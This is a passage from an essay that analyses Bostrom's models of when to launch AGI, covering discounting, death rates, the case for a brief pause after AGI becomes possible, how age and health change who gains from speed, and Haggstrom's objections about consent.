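At a discount rate of 3%, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year now. The 1,400 years then count as 33 and the 40 years as 18. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the break-even risk falls from 97% to 44%, a far bigger reduction than Bostrom's risk aversion produces. In the timing model, discounting usually favors waiting because it shrinks the distant reward. But if life after a success is much better, discounting can favor an earlier launch, because waiting also postpones the improvement. When life is twice as good, 3% discounting raises the launch threshold from 19% to 25%.

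The fourth row replaces Bostrom's 2.5% death rate with the current rate of about 0.8%. At that rate, a 20% risk justifies waiting almost 11 years instead of eight months. People now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, so the justified wait would be somewhat shorter. The last row uses the six-year gain that the LEAP forecasts implied. With so little to gain from a launch, people lose little by waiting until it is quite safe.

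Calculation errors can also affect these results. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended Jones's model to include pauses, and posted a correction in August 2025 because the original code had sometimes missed the best answer. With the corrected code, pausing was optimal for some input values.

### A pause near the end

Bostrom doubts that safety improves at a steady rate. Until AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems and develop theories. Once it exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He therefore supposes that safety progress is very rapid for the first few weeks or months after AGI exists, fast for about another year, and slower after that. Under these assumptions, he sums up the best approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It is often best to pause for months or a few years after AGI becomes possible but before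 people deploy it widely, and it can even be worth speeding up the earlier work to reach that point sooner.

The plan depends on someone being willing and able to stop at the right moment. In another version of the model, developers keep testing the system and launch only when the results are good enough. The tests can usually identify a terrible system but can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Bostrom acknowledges that tests are useful only if the people in charge act on the results. A company with a three-month lead can't pause for a year without being overtaken, and hurrying towards AGI may leave every company with less time to pause.

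Medical progress from other sources would make waiting less harmful. Bostrom thinks even a 50-year delay might make sense if people became confident that a treatment would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. Most people could then still expect to be alive when the delay ended.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for a slowdown to gain "an extra year or two". He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Bostrom often recommends a pause of about that length, but would save it until AGI is possible.

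In the basic model, with the risk falling by 10% a year, a two-year delay adds 94 years to an expectation of 700 years if the initial risk is 50%. The same delay reduces an expectation of 1,120 years by two if the risk is 20%, and an expectation of 1,260 years by 34 if the risk is 10%. With the more realistic death rate of 0.8%, the delay adds about eight years even at an initial risk of 10%. So a delay of a year or two seems to benefit the average person unless the risk is already well below 10%. This assumes people use the time to make AI safer, since a delay that leaves the risk unchanged only postpones the benefits.

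Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early, so that people lose patience before the dangerous stage. Work might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might advance explosively afterwards. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive because it ends automatically when a competitor catches up. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra was a small step of this kind. A government moratorium could last longer but might exempt the military. An international agreement could close that loophole, but only with strict enforcement, which Bostrom fears could itself become oppressive.

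### Who gains from speed

An average for the whole population hides large differences between people. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, and a success gives everyone 1,400 years. With the death rates used earlier for the effects of anti-aging treatments, the man of 85 has about a 7% chance of dying each year, so he should want an immediate launch, even at a risk of almost 40%. The woman of 40 should prefer to wait about 13 years, until the risk is around 5%, and a 31-year-old, who is close to the world's median age, about 17 years. These death rates are for rich countries, and people who face higher ones should prefer a shorter wait.

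Health matters for the same reason. A 40-year-old whose disease gives her a 7% chance of dying each year is in much the same position as the man of 85. Bostrom adds that people whose lives are poor or miserable have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

Jones's model gives a similar result for income. With a γ of 2 and a yearly risk of 2%, his planner refuses to run the AI on behalf of the average American. For someone who consumes half as much, a year of life is worth only 2.5 times their yearly consumption instead of six times, so 10% growth is worth the risk.

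Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favors an earlier launch. This is reasonable if the treatments and the money reach them, since poor people who share the risk of extinction but never get the treatments have no reason to want an earlier launch. Many LEAP forecasters doubted that these benefits would reach the worst off, even in the United States.

Another objection, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, is that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. On this view, an early launch endangers the young, who haven't yet had their 70 years, and offers the old almost nothing. Bostrom replies that extra years seem unattractive today because they often bring illness and loneliness, which successful AI is supposed to remove. His reply is convincing if aging becomes reversible, but weaker for someone who expects AI to add only a few years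 at the end of an ordinary old age.

People also care about their relatives. A grandmother might accept a delay for the sake of her grandchildren, while a young man might want to hurry for the sake of his parents. Bostrom thinks these preferences roughly cancel out.

### Whose decision it is

Haggstrom objects that the model ignores people's wishes for later generations. A defender might answer that people are confused and would, on reflection, want what the calculation recommends. Haggstrom regards this answer as paternalism. He rejects paternalism that offers people very long lives in exchange for a 95% chance that everyone dies, though he doesn't reject all paternalism.

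People generally spend far more on themselves and their living relatives than on anyone who might be born centuries from now, which gives Bostrom some support. But people can care less about later generations and still care whether there are any. Even a small concern could change which launch date is better when two are almost equally good in the model, as with a two-year delay at a 20% risk.

Consent would matter even if the model described everyone's preferences perfectly. A surgeon who correctly judges that an operation is in a patient's interest still needs the patient's consent. Haggstrom thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban on superintelligence, which he says might be going too far. He instead asks for informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population.

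A self-interested majority would probably choose a longer wait than Bostrom's average suggests, since about half the world is younger than the 31-year-old in the example, who preferred a wait of 17 years to one of eight months. Delay, like launching, has a consent problem, because the man of 85 would almost certainly die during the wait without having agreed to it. However, he would die of causes that already exist, while a launch would create a new danger for billions of people who had refused it. The people who want to launch therefore have more to justify, though his interests still count.

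Informed consent would also require telling voters how large the risk is, but experts' estimates range from under 0.01% to over 95%. People could still vote on a rule, such as no launch until independent evaluators put the risk below an agreed figure. They would have to trust the evaluators, and they could not consent on behalf of children too young to vote.

In reply to a similar objection, Bostrom noted that patients make the final decision about surgery, and that working out the trade-offs can help whoever has to decide. He maintains that his analysis alone implies no policy, but he offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which is advice about speed, as a possible practical conclusion for anyone who wants one. A government that followed this advice would be adopting his assumptions about death rates, lifespans and whose welfare counts, as well as his calculations.
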